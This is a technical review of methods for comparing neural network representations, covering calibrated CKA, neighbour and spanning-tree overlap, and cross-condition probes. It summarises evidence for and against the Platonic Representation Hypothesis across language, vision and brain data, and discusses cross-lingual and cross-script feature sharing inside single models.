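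### Why deeper models look more alike

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600.

The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the chance scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most about μ + cσ√(log M), where c is a constant. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.4 for 1,600. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so a real model has fewer independent scores than layer pairs. The bound also grows slowly with M, and σ may be small, so depth alone need not inflate the maximum score by much.

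Larger models are usually wider and deeper than smaller ones. Greater width raises the score each pair of layers would get by chance, and greater depth adds more pairs to choose from. Both effects raise raw CKA as models grow, which is the same trend the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts.

### Null calibration

Debiased CKA corrects for width, but only for CKA, and it does not address the search over layers. Gröger and colleagues proposed a procedure that corrects for both and works with any similarity score. To compare two models by their best-matching layers, one proceeds as follows:

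1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the rows of model B, so that its vector for one sentence is now paired with model A's vector for another. Use the same shuffle for all of model B's layers.
3. Recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 500 times.
5. Pool the shuffled results with the original one and find the 95th percentile. Call this threshold τ.
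6. Report (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ.

Suppose the observed score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.52. The calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17. If the threshold were 0.02, as it might be for a neighbour score, the calibrated score would be about 0.59.

Shuffling preserves each model's width, number of layers and geometry, and removes only the matching of the two models' representations by input. The threshold therefore reflects how much similarity these two models would show by chance, without relying on a formula that assumes idealised random data.

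The last step includes a division because width also inflates the score when two models are related. Suppose their true CKA is 0.25 and each has a layer of 4,096 equally variable neurons. With 1,024 inputs, the raw score would be about 0.85, compared with 0.80 for unrelated models. Subtracting the chance level leaves only 0.05. Dividing that by 0.20, the gap between the chance level and the maximum score of 1, gives back 0.25. The actual procedure gives slightly less because it uses the 95th percentile of the chance scores instead of their average.

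Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data where they knew the right answer. They generated unrelated tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, from both normal and heavier-tailed distributions. Raw CKA rose with the number of dimensions, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero and exceeded the threshold by chance no more than 5% of the time. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger.

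A separate test varied the depth of two unrelated synthetic models from 2 to 128 layers each. The highest raw similarity between any pair of their layers rose with the number of layers, but the calibrated maximum did not. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still inflated the score, so the shuffled runs have to repeat the search over layers as well as the scoring. On data without that search, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, which is a useful check because the two methods calculate their corrections differently.

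The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that if the models were unrelated, all pairings of their rows would be equally likely. This assumption fails when inputs come in groups. Suppose the inputs are ten sentences from each of a hundred news articles. Sentences from the same article share names and vocabulary, so the sample contains far fewer than a thousand independent cases, and an unrestricted shuffle can make chance agreement look rarer than it is. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting shuffles to preserve the groups, for example by exchanging sentences only within an article.

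After calibration, a positive score shows only that two models agree more than unrelated models would. It does not show what they have in common. Two language models would easily get a positive score if both separated long sentences from short ones.

### Scores that separate different kinds of agreement

The neighbour score is local and uses only the identities of neighbours, while calibrated CKA covers all pairs and depends on the sizes of dot products. Because the scores differ in more than one way, a neighbour score that rises with model size while calibrated CKA does not doesn't necessarily mean that models agree about local structure but not global structure. Newer measures try to change one of these properties at a time.

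#### Neighbourhood-weighted RSA

Wu and Khosla's neighbourhood-weighted RSA uses the same correlation as ordinary RSA but weights the pairs of inputs differently. It ranks all pairs by distance once in each model, then computes a weighted correlation between the two sets of ranks. In the simpler version, a pair has weight 1 if either input is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. Increasing k includes more pairs, and at k = n − 1, where n is the number of inputs, the result is ordinary RSA. The local and global scores reported earlier for language models, about 0.10 and 0.53, came from this measure.

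The two ends of this scale are hard to compare because, when k is small, the way pairs are selected makes the correlation between unrelated models negative. Most of the selected pairs are close in one model and at an arbitrary distance in the other. If the ranks are independent and evenly spread, the expected correlation is about −0.6, so a local score of 0.10 can be well above chance.

Wu and Khosla's second version avoids this bias. It gives each pair a weight that falls smoothly with distance in both models. The two models' contributions multiply, so unrelated models should score close to zero. This version also showed much weaker agreement among nearby sentences. Noise could still explain part of the gap, because nearby pairs differ little in distance and the same amount of noise disturbs their order more.

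#### Counterfactual RSA

Counterfactual RSA, also from Wu and Khosla, is a way to find out what two models agree about. Model A's distances stay as they were. For model B, the researcher measures the distance from each original sentence to altered versions of the others:

D_B(i, j) = distance between B's vector for sentence i and B's vector for the altered sentence j

The correlation with model A's distances falls if the alteration changes something that matters for the agreement, and otherwise stays the same. One pair of sentences in the test was "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", which share most of their words but contradict each other. Another pair was "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president".

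If altering the sentences lowers the agreement score, the agreement depends on something the alteration changed. That need not be the meaning, since replacing "nobody" with "a person" also changes the words. If swapping the president and the doctor does not lower the score, the agreement on these sentences probably depends mostly on which words they contain and little on who did what to whom.

#### Spanning-tree overlap

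You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, set out to separate scale (local or global) from the type of information (which inputs are linked, or how far apart they are). They needed a global measure that, like the neighbour score, does not depend on exact distances, and they used the minimum spanning tree. To build one, link the two closest inputs, then keep adding the shortest remaining link that joins two unconnected groups. The process ends when n − 1 links connect all n inputs. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common:

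overlap(X, Y) = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

In the six-word example, each tree has five links. The three links between translations appear in both trees, but the two that join the pairs differ, so the overlap is 0.6. For unrelated models, the overlap would average 2/n for n inputs, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

To bring distances back in, You and colleagues keep the same shared links but give each one a weight between 0 and 1:

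weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the lengths of the link in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. The parameter τ (unrelated to the calibration threshold) sets how strict the comparison is. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. Applying the same weights to shared neighbours gives four combinations (local or global, with or without distances), all of which go through null calibration.

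This design makes it easier to tell whether a result comes from scale or from distances, but the tree is only partly global. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap and the neighbour score are therefore somewhat correlated by construction. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure and that others may behave differently.

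### Measuring abstraction inside one model

The scores so far compare two models, but abstraction is a property of a single model. High accuracy from a linear probe, the obvious tool for measuring abstraction, is weak evidence of it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents size the same way in English and French. She trains a probe on examples from both languages to separate "small" and "petit" from "large" and "grand", and it scores nearly 100% on new sentences. The layer might have one direction for size that works in both languages, or it might store the four words at unrelated positions that the probe's boundary happens to divide correctly.

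The second possibility is a danger in wide layers. In n − 1 or more dimensions, a linear boundary can split almost any set of n points into any two groups. If noise is low, a linear probe on a layer with thousands of neurons could therefore perfectly separate a thousand conditions that were divided arbitrarily. Ordinary probe accuracy can improve with width for this reason alone.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) proposed a stricter test, called cross-condition generalisation, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. The experimenter trains the probe under some conditions and tests it under others not used in training. For example, one can train a probe to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones (*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*). For the size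 words, the researcher would train the probe on English and test it on French.

The difference is easy to see with coordinates. Suppose a layer represents the words as follows:

- "small" (0, 0) and "large" (1, 0)
- "petit" (0, 1) and "grand" (1, 1)

A probe trained on the English words learns to call a word large if its first number is above one half. The rule also works for French, so the cross-condition score is 100%. The second number still records the language, which shows that a layer can be abstract with respect to language without discarding it. Now suppose another layer uses three numbers:

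- "small" (0, 0, 0) and "large" (1, 0, 0)
- "petit" (1, 1, 0) and "grand" (0, 1, 1)

A probe trained on all four words can still separate the small ones from the large ones perfectly. But the rule learned from English gets both French words wrong, so the cross-condition score is 0%. A score below the chance level of 50% means the layer encodes the distinction in both conditions but in opposite directions. Below-chance scores also occur in real data. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), a classifier learned to tell left from right using brain activity related to a person's own position in a game. It scored 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 on the position of the prey they were not chasing, both far from chance.

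Bernardi and colleagues developed the measure for recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct responses switched without warning between two sets of rules, or contexts. The four images and two contexts gave eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. For each division, the researchers trained a classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the remaining two, then averaged the results over all the ways of choosing the test conditions.

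After an image appeared, ordinary decoding of the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex was about 90% accurate, but the cross-condition generalisation score was at chance. In a neighbouring area just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was about the same, and the cross-condition score was about 80%. When the monkeys made mistakes, the cross-condition score for context fell significantly in all three brain areas studied, while ordinary accuracy did not change significantly.

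They also trained an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. In the second hidden layer, an ordinary probe could recover all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, including arbitrary divisions irrelevant to the task. Cross-condition scores, unlike probe accuracy, distinguished the two divisions the network had learned to report, which were the only ones to score significantly above chance.

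A cross-condition score also needs a baseline, because with only a few conditions, a random arrangement of points will sometimes generalise well by chance. Bernardi and colleagues therefore moved the centre of each condition to a random position, kept the spread of points around it similar, and recomputed the score many times. This is a stricter test than shuffling the labels, because a random arrangement still allows ordinary decoding and lacks only the relationship between conditions.

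The result also depends on which conditions the experimenter holds out. A probe that transfers from English to French shows abstraction across those two languages, but perhaps only across their shared alphabet and related words. Transfer from English to Chinese would be stronger evidence of abstraction. The held-out conditions are new to the probe but usually not to the network, whose training data included plenty of French. Bernardi and colleagues note that their monkeys had also met all eight conditions many times. They assume that transfer between familiar conditions is a good guide to how an animal would cope with new ones, but their experiment did not test this.

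## Comparisons of separately trained language and vision models

The hardest test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is to compare models trained on different kinds of data. Two language models may have similar representations because they were trained on many of the same web pages, but a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text share no training examples. Researchers give pictures to the vision model and their captions to the language model, then check whether pictures that are close together in the vision model's representation space have captions that are close together in the language model's. Several groups have done this since 2024, often with the same models and pictures. Their results differ mainly because they used different scores and searched for neighbours among different numbers of pictures.

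### Neighbour overlap and language-model quality

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models came from three open families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models included ordinary image classifiers, DINOv2 (Meta models trained on unlabelled images) and CLIP (OpenAI models trained on pictures paired with captions). For each pair of models, they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 at every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

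Language models that were better at predicting a sample of web text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear. The agreement was still small. The highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. As expected, CLIP agreed with the language models more than the other vision models did, and it agreed less after further training on image classification alone. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

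The result depended heavily on the choice of score. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also compares the similarity each model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That argument is fair, but their main evidence still comes from neighbour overlap, a score they adopted after CKA had shown little. The trend also became less clear as they widened the neighbourhoods. Bangachev and colleagues list this dependence on neighbour overlap among the puzzles that the hypothesis has yet to resolve.

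The same study's comparison of 78 vision models provides limited evidence about the effect of size, because 61 of them were ResNets, an older design, in just two sizes. One ResNet was untrained, and the other 60 differed mainly in the image collections they were trained on, some of which were synthetic. The finding that more competent vision models agree more with one another therefore largely reflects differences in training data.

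### The same comparison after calibration

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 1,024 pictures. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs, and ranked the language models by how well they predicted text. They calculated how strongly each similarity score correlated with this ranking, before and after null calibration. Null calibration removes the agreement that wide layers and a search over many layers produce by chance.

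| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the trend disappeared for the scores that depend on all pairs of pictures, but nearly all of it remained for neighbour overlap. All 204 model pairs still agreed significantly more than shuffled pairs did on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The representations of pictures and captions therefore share some global structure, but there is little evidence that better language models share more of it with vision models.

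How much of the global trend remains is uncertain. Calibrated linear CKA and calibrated debiased CKA should measure nearly the same thing, yet one gives a correlation of 0.45, which is not negligible, and the other gives zero. The loss of the CKA trend does little to weaken the 2024 evidence, which never relied on CKA, but it weakens the broader idea that models converge on a single geometry more.

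Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only close pairs but still depends on how close they are. After calibration, it showed no agreement. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours but not in the distances between them, and they named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because two models can share neighbourhoods without sharing their whole geometry.

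A comparison of the same three language-model families with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, on 1,024 captioned clips gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. Neighbour overlap rose with the quality of the language model for the two larger video models, but changed little for the two smaller ones, probably because they had not captured enough for the language model's representations to match.

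### Searching among millions of pictures

All of these results come from about a thousand pictures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries but enlarged the gallery, the set of items searched for each model's neighbours, first to one million Wikipedia images and then to 15 million images from the web. For DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. The last figure means that the two models had the same nearest neighbour for only about one picture in a thousand.

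Their example is a photograph of a car. In a small gallery, the nearest picture and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. A large gallery has thousands of cars, so the vision model finds one photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they belong to different cars.

Having more candidates to choose from reduced agreement much less between models of the same modality. Their overlap at most halved as the gallery grew, while overlap between language and vision models fell about fiftyfold at k = 1. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour about 60% of the time at every gallery size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so between 35% and 45% of the time. Overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model was lower but also fairly stable.

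These controls are a somewhat easier test, because both models in a pair receive the same input, whereas a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. If no caption mentions the angle of the car, no language model could match the vision model's choice. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini, Google's multimodal model, write descriptions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. Overlap was higher with the long descriptions but still fell as the gallery grew. It also fell when they chose the best layers again at each gallery size and when they used other language and vision models. Most of the matches that remained in the largest galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

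#### Why the "local" agreement may be coarse

Ten neighbours make up about 1% of a gallery of 1,024 pictures, so they are a less local group there than in a larger gallery. In a gallery of 15 million, 1% is 150,000 pictures. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the gallery so that it always covered 1%, overlap stayed stable. With a million pictures, the trend with language-model quality vanished at k = 10 but came back when k covered 1% of the gallery.

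They therefore argue that the agreement Gröger and colleagues described as local is agreement about broad categories. In a sparse gallery, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog are whichever other dogs and animals it contains, so two models can share neighbours just by recognising the category. On this reading, the neighbour overlap that survived calibration and the CKA agreement that stopped growing both reflect the same coarse structure.

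This explains well why the scores fall, but the fall does not mean that the two models agree less, because each model represents the 1,024 queries the same way whatever the gallery. When the researchers enlarged a gallery of labelled ImageNet photographs, RSA and CKA between the models hardly changed, while overlap at fixed k dropped. With a larger gallery, the neighbour score depends on finer distinctions, and these models mostly do not agree on those.

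Neighbour overlap can also fall mainly because of how a dataset is built. In one dataset, each caption came with 12 computer-generated pictures. As Koepke and colleagues added these pictures, overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because a picture's nearest neighbours became other pictures made for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours were other captions. RSA and CKA barely changed on the same data, and the researchers treat the drop in overlap as a flaw in the score rather than as evidence against convergence.

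#### How far agreement extends on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues studied what language and vision models share by comparing the agreement between a language model and a vision model with the agreement between two vision models. They used ImageNet photographs, captions written by Gemini, and calibrated scores. Agreement between language and vision models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the activations vary most, while RSA weights every pair of pictures equally.

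They then kept only the directions of greatest variation in each model and added the others back in order. RSA similarity between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with just three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. In the same test, similarity barely fell between two vision models or between two language models. The remaining directions therefore hold structure that models of one modality share with each other but not with models of the other modality.

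Longer captions raised agreement between the vision and language models, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the separate perceptual world of each species.

One of their own results fits this conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, the language–vision pairs reached 77–85% of the RSA between vision models, compared with 51–58% for all pictures together. When they compared only the average position of each class, language–vision RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, the two modalities match about as well within categories as between them. This may be partly because RSA between vision models is also lower within a class. Still,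 "only coarse categories" seems too strong when the captions are detailed.

#### Sound and video

The researchers repeated the gallery test with 100,000 captioned videos and 100,000 captioned audio clips. Again, overlap at small fixed k fell as the gallery grew, but it stayed stable when k was set to 1% of the gallery's size. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video model. There was no such trend for audio, possibly because the audio captions were very short.

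### Whether newer language models continue the trend

The 2024 study predicted that agreement would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 pictures with 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a line relating the older models' benchmark results to their agreement with DINOv2, then used it to predict the newer models' agreement. They measured the accuracy of these predictions with R², which is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than using the newer models' average agreement for every model, and negative if they are worse.

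R² was 0.30 for HellaSwag and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text, so the old trend partly continued. It was negative for the other four benchmarks: −0.58 for science questions (ARC), −0.66 for general knowledge (MMLU), −1.41 for logical reasoning (LogiQA2) and −1.75 for GSM8K. The newest models had improved greatly on these four benchmarks without agreeing more with DINOv2. The result was similar for all four sizes of DINOv2 and when the researchers left out models trained further after the text-prediction stage.

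A negative R² shows that the old line fits poorly, but there could still be a weaker trend. The original captions may also be part of the problem. Koepke and colleagues found that the representations of two language models from different families were less similar on these captions (RSA of 0.75) than on Gemini's descriptions of the same pictures (0.92 or higher). If the captions are too poor for language models to represent them similarly, they also limit how similar any language model's representations can be to a vision model's.

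In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues followed this up in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* with 21 language models and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The correlation between agreement and MMLU results was moderate (0.46) on the Wikipedia captions, and weak and not statistically significant (0.26) on a set of short synthetic captions. On DOCCI, a dataset with long, careful captions written by people, it was 0.66, and calibration did not change it. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so it seems to depend on how clean and informative the captions are rather than how long they are.

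On DOCCI, agreement with vision models had a correlation of 0.73 with performance on ARC, but no significant correlation with performance on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this agreement is related more to knowledge about the world, which pictures also contain, than to mathematical reasoning. That would explain some of the flattening, since much of the recent progress in language models has been in reasoning.

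Herbst and colleagues' result partly answers Koepke and colleagues, because the trend still appears in a set that includes newer models. But the set also includes older and weaker models, such as BLOOMZ, and a correlation over the whole range can be strong even if agreement has levelled off among the strongest models. Koepke and colleagues used a harder test, predicting new models from old ones. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so their results do not address the objection that this measures only coarse agreement.

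Their most useful addition is a set of reference points for judging the scores. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models had a neighbour overlap above 0.3, while two models of the same modality reached about 0.5. The overlap between the separately trained models was higher than the overlap between the image and text vectors of CLIP, which was trained to match the two. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model built for the same purpose as CLIP, scored higher than both. Agreement between modalities peaked in the later layers, but never in the last one. About 100 of the language models' thousands of dimensions were enough to reproduce most of this agreement.

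### Which items are linked and how far apart they are

A different challenge to the Aristotelian hypothesis came from You and colleagues. Neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in scale and in whether they take distances into account, so the researchers also used spanning-tree overlap, which is global but ignores distances.

They used the same 1,024 pictures and 204 pairs. After calibration, tree overlap was significant for every pair and, like neighbour overlap, generally rose with the size of both the language model and the vision model. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). Some of this similarity is built into the scores, but the result shows that agreement about links extends beyond separate small neighbourhoods.

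A further test also required the shared links to have similar lengths. With a lenient requirement (τ = 1), the local score kept 86% of its value and the global score 83%. With a stricter one (τ = 0.1), the scores kept 39% and 35%, and at τ = 0.01 both kept less than 6%. A stricter requirement is bound to lower the scores, so these figures alone prove little. More importantly, the trend with model size also weakened, at both the local and global scales and for both kinds of model. Larger models agree more about which items belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about exact distances.

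Fewer pairs had significant global agreement than significant local agreement only under very strict distance requirements. At τ = 0.001, all 204 pairs still had significant local agreement, but only 85% had significant global agreement. At τ = 0.0001, these shares fell to 90% and 40%. The researchers obtained similar results with a different definition of distance that accounts for how the points are spread around each location. They also repeated the test with 143 pairs of video and language models. All had significant overlap on both scores, and stricter distance requirements again flattened the trend.

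The distinction between links and distances explains the calibrated results better than the distinction between local and global. It does not resolve Koepke and colleagues' objection, however, because You and colleagues also used only 1,024 pictures. In a gallery of millions, nearest neighbours in language and vision models almost never match. Many of a tree's links join nearest neighbours, so tree overlap would probably fall in a gallery that large too.

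### Agreement between language models

Comparing two language models avoids the problem of captions, because both receive the same text. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models, from GPT-2 to more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They always used the second-to-last layer, so they didn't inflate the scores by searching over layers. On sentences from the web, their neighbourhood-weighted version of RSA gave about 0.10 when the neighbourhoods covered 0.5% of the sentences, 0.31 at 20%, and 0.53 over all pairs.

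Wu and Khosla found strong global agreement and weak local agreement, while Gröger and colleagues found that only local agreement grows with capability. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the level of agreement and the second concerns how it changes. For example, two small models might score 0.05 among close neighbours and 0.50 overall, and two large models 0.15 and 0.50. Local agreement would be lower than global agreement at both sizes, but only local agreement would grow.

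The scores also measure different things. Neighbour overlap compares which items are neighbours, while Wu and Khosla's score compares the order of distances among items that are close. A sentence could have the same ten neighbours in two models, but a different one of the ten could be closest in each. You and colleagues found something similar with links and their lengths.

#### Sentences that share meaning or grammar

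Web sentences differ widely in topic, so two models might score well just by separating sentences about cooking from those about football. To rule this out, Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences that had something in common and measured RSA within each group. For comparison, RSA was 0.48 across the varied sentences they drew the groups from.

| What the sentences in a group share | Average RSA within groups |
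|---|---|
| The task or the correct answer | 0.52 |
| The meaning, in different words | 0.50 |
| The surrounding context | 0.46 |
| The relations described, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| The grammatical form, with different words and meanings | 0.33 |

Agreement therefore involves more than topic. When sentences all have the same meaning, any agreement between the models must be mostly about wording and style, so high agreement does not by itself show that what the models share is abstract.

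#### Which changes reduce agreement

Counterfactual RSA tests what the agreement depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other altered versions. The score hardly fell when the alterations swapped who did what to whom ("the president advised the doctor"), changed how clauses fit together, or reversed the order of two sentences in a story. On these sentences, the agreement seems to depend mostly on which words are present.

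Logical scope was the exception. When Wu and Khosla replaced sentences such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", RSA fell from 0.43 to 0.18. The changed words could explain part of this drop, but the drop was smallest in the first layer, where individual words should matter most, and grew towards the middle of the network. This suggests the models also share some sensitivity to negation itself.

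In two further tests, paraphrasing the second model's sentences lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling their word order lowered it to 0.22. The similarity between the models therefore depends on more than which words the sentences contain, even though swapping the president and the doctor had little effect. Scrambling may have had a larger effect than the swap because the swapped sentence is still ordinary English about the same people, whereas scrambled text is unlike almost anything the models saw in training.

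When both models received the same unnatural text, agreement fell but did not disappear. RSA was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences made of invented words, and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Invented words have no meaning, so a good part of the agreement between language models must come from something other than meaning, such as spelling or how the models split words into tokens.

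### Agreement with brain recordings

If networks and brains both approach the same representation of reality, larger and better models should also match brain recordings more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this prediction explicitly. Huh and colleagues cite research in which networks substantially matched brain activity, but training data and the generality of a network's representations seemed to explain much of the match, so this is weaker evidence about size itself. Gröger and colleagues add that the choice of score can change which models appear most brain-like, and that predicting brain activity from very wide layers can inflate the result. A larger model's better raw match could therefore come partly from its width.

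### The claims that survive

The modest claim that holds up in every test is that separately trained vision and language models group things similarly at a coarse level, well above chance. This holds after calibration, for both still images and video, and whether one compares neighbours or spanning-tree links. It also holds in a gallery of millions of items if the neighbourhood size increases with the gallery size.

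There is good evidence that, among the models in the 2024 study, better language models share more of this coarse structure with vision models. For newer models, whether this holds depends on the quality of the captions and on which abilities define a better model. The evidence does not support the claim that vision and language models are approaching a single geometry. Their closest matches among millions of pictures are rarely the same, the agreement between their exact distances grows little, and they remain much less alike than two models of the same modality.

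Most of these studies ranked models by performance, so they provide little evidence about size as a separate cause. The closest evidence comes from You and colleagues, who found that larger models within a family generally matched models of the other modality more closely. Models in a family usually have similar designs and training data, so size is a more likely explanation within a family than across families. But the larger models also predict text better, so performance could still explain the result.

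## Features shared across languages, scripts and formats inside one model

To test whether a single model has one shared code for a concept, researchers give it the same content in different forms and check whether the same features become active. Agreement between models does not settle this question. In the best-known result, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. Later studies tested more sizes and other forms, such as a second script or computer code. They generally found more sharing in larger models, but model family and length of training also had large effects.

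### Anthropic's overlap measurement

Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded the features that became active anywhere in the paragraph, layer by layer. If A and B are the sets of active features for two versions, the overlap at that layer is

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph divided by the number active in at least one. It runs from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical sets). The baseline is the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

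Suppose an English paragraph activates 400 features at some layer and its French translation activates 350, with 150 in common. The union has 400 + 350 − 150 = 600 features, so the overlap is 150/600, or 0.25. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 350 features but shares only 50 with the English one, the overlap is 50/700, or about 0.07. The difference must come from something the translations have in common, such as their meaning or the names they mention. When the set sizes are fixed, the overlap grows proportionally faster than the number of shared features. For two sets of 400, increasing the shared features by two-thirds, from 160 to about 267, doubles the overlap from 0.25 to 0.5.

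Overlap peaked in the middle layers, as expected. It was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where shared spellings can explain little of the gain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages as the smaller model does.

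The comparison still covers only two models, and the result would look the same if the smaller one had simply learned less Chinese. Each model also needs its own learned dictionary. A dictionary that splits "small" into an English entry and a Chinese entry lowers the measured overlap, while one that merges unrelated concepts raises it. The machine translations are a smaller concern. They may follow the original more closely than human translations would, but that would raise the overlap in both models.

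#### Why longer texts overlap more

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported in a September follow-up in *Circuits Updates* that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. This may be because a longer text gives every feature more chances to become active for reasons unrelated to meaning, which would undermine the measurement. If each feature had an independent probability p of becoming active somewhere in a text, two unrelated texts would have an overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 for p = 0.1 and 0.33 for p = 0.5. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it reads more context.

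To find out, Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The features active in the two languages usually overlapped more for last sentences than for first sentences, although last sentences were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the overlap was smaller for last sentences. Chance activations should have affected first and last sentences equally, so this favours the second explanation. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It may only mean that the model keeps track of the topic, which is clear in both languages by the end of a paragraph.

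### One language in two scripts

Translations rarely preserve meaning exactly, but a change of script can. Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple mapping converts one to the other. The two versions of a sentence have the same meaning and wording, but a language model receives entirely different tokens. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used this to test five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters on 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne compared the features active at the last token, using Google DeepMind's published sparse autoencoders for these models.

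| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, different script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, different script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The overlap between scripts rose with each increase in model size, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell. The gap between the two overlaps grew from 0.08 to 0.44, one of the clearest trends with size in this literature. Karne concludes that changing the script alters the features less than rewording the sentence does, which is true on average but only holds in models above 1 billion parameters. At 1 billion, the two changes had about the same effect, and in the smallest model, rewording preserved more features than changing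 the script did.

Larger models were therefore more abstract with respect to script, but it is much less clear that this was true of wording. The overlap between paraphrases fell with model size when they were in the same script, and stayed flat when they were in different scripts. Karne suggests that larger models have finer features, which distinguish paraphrases that a small model would treat as the same.

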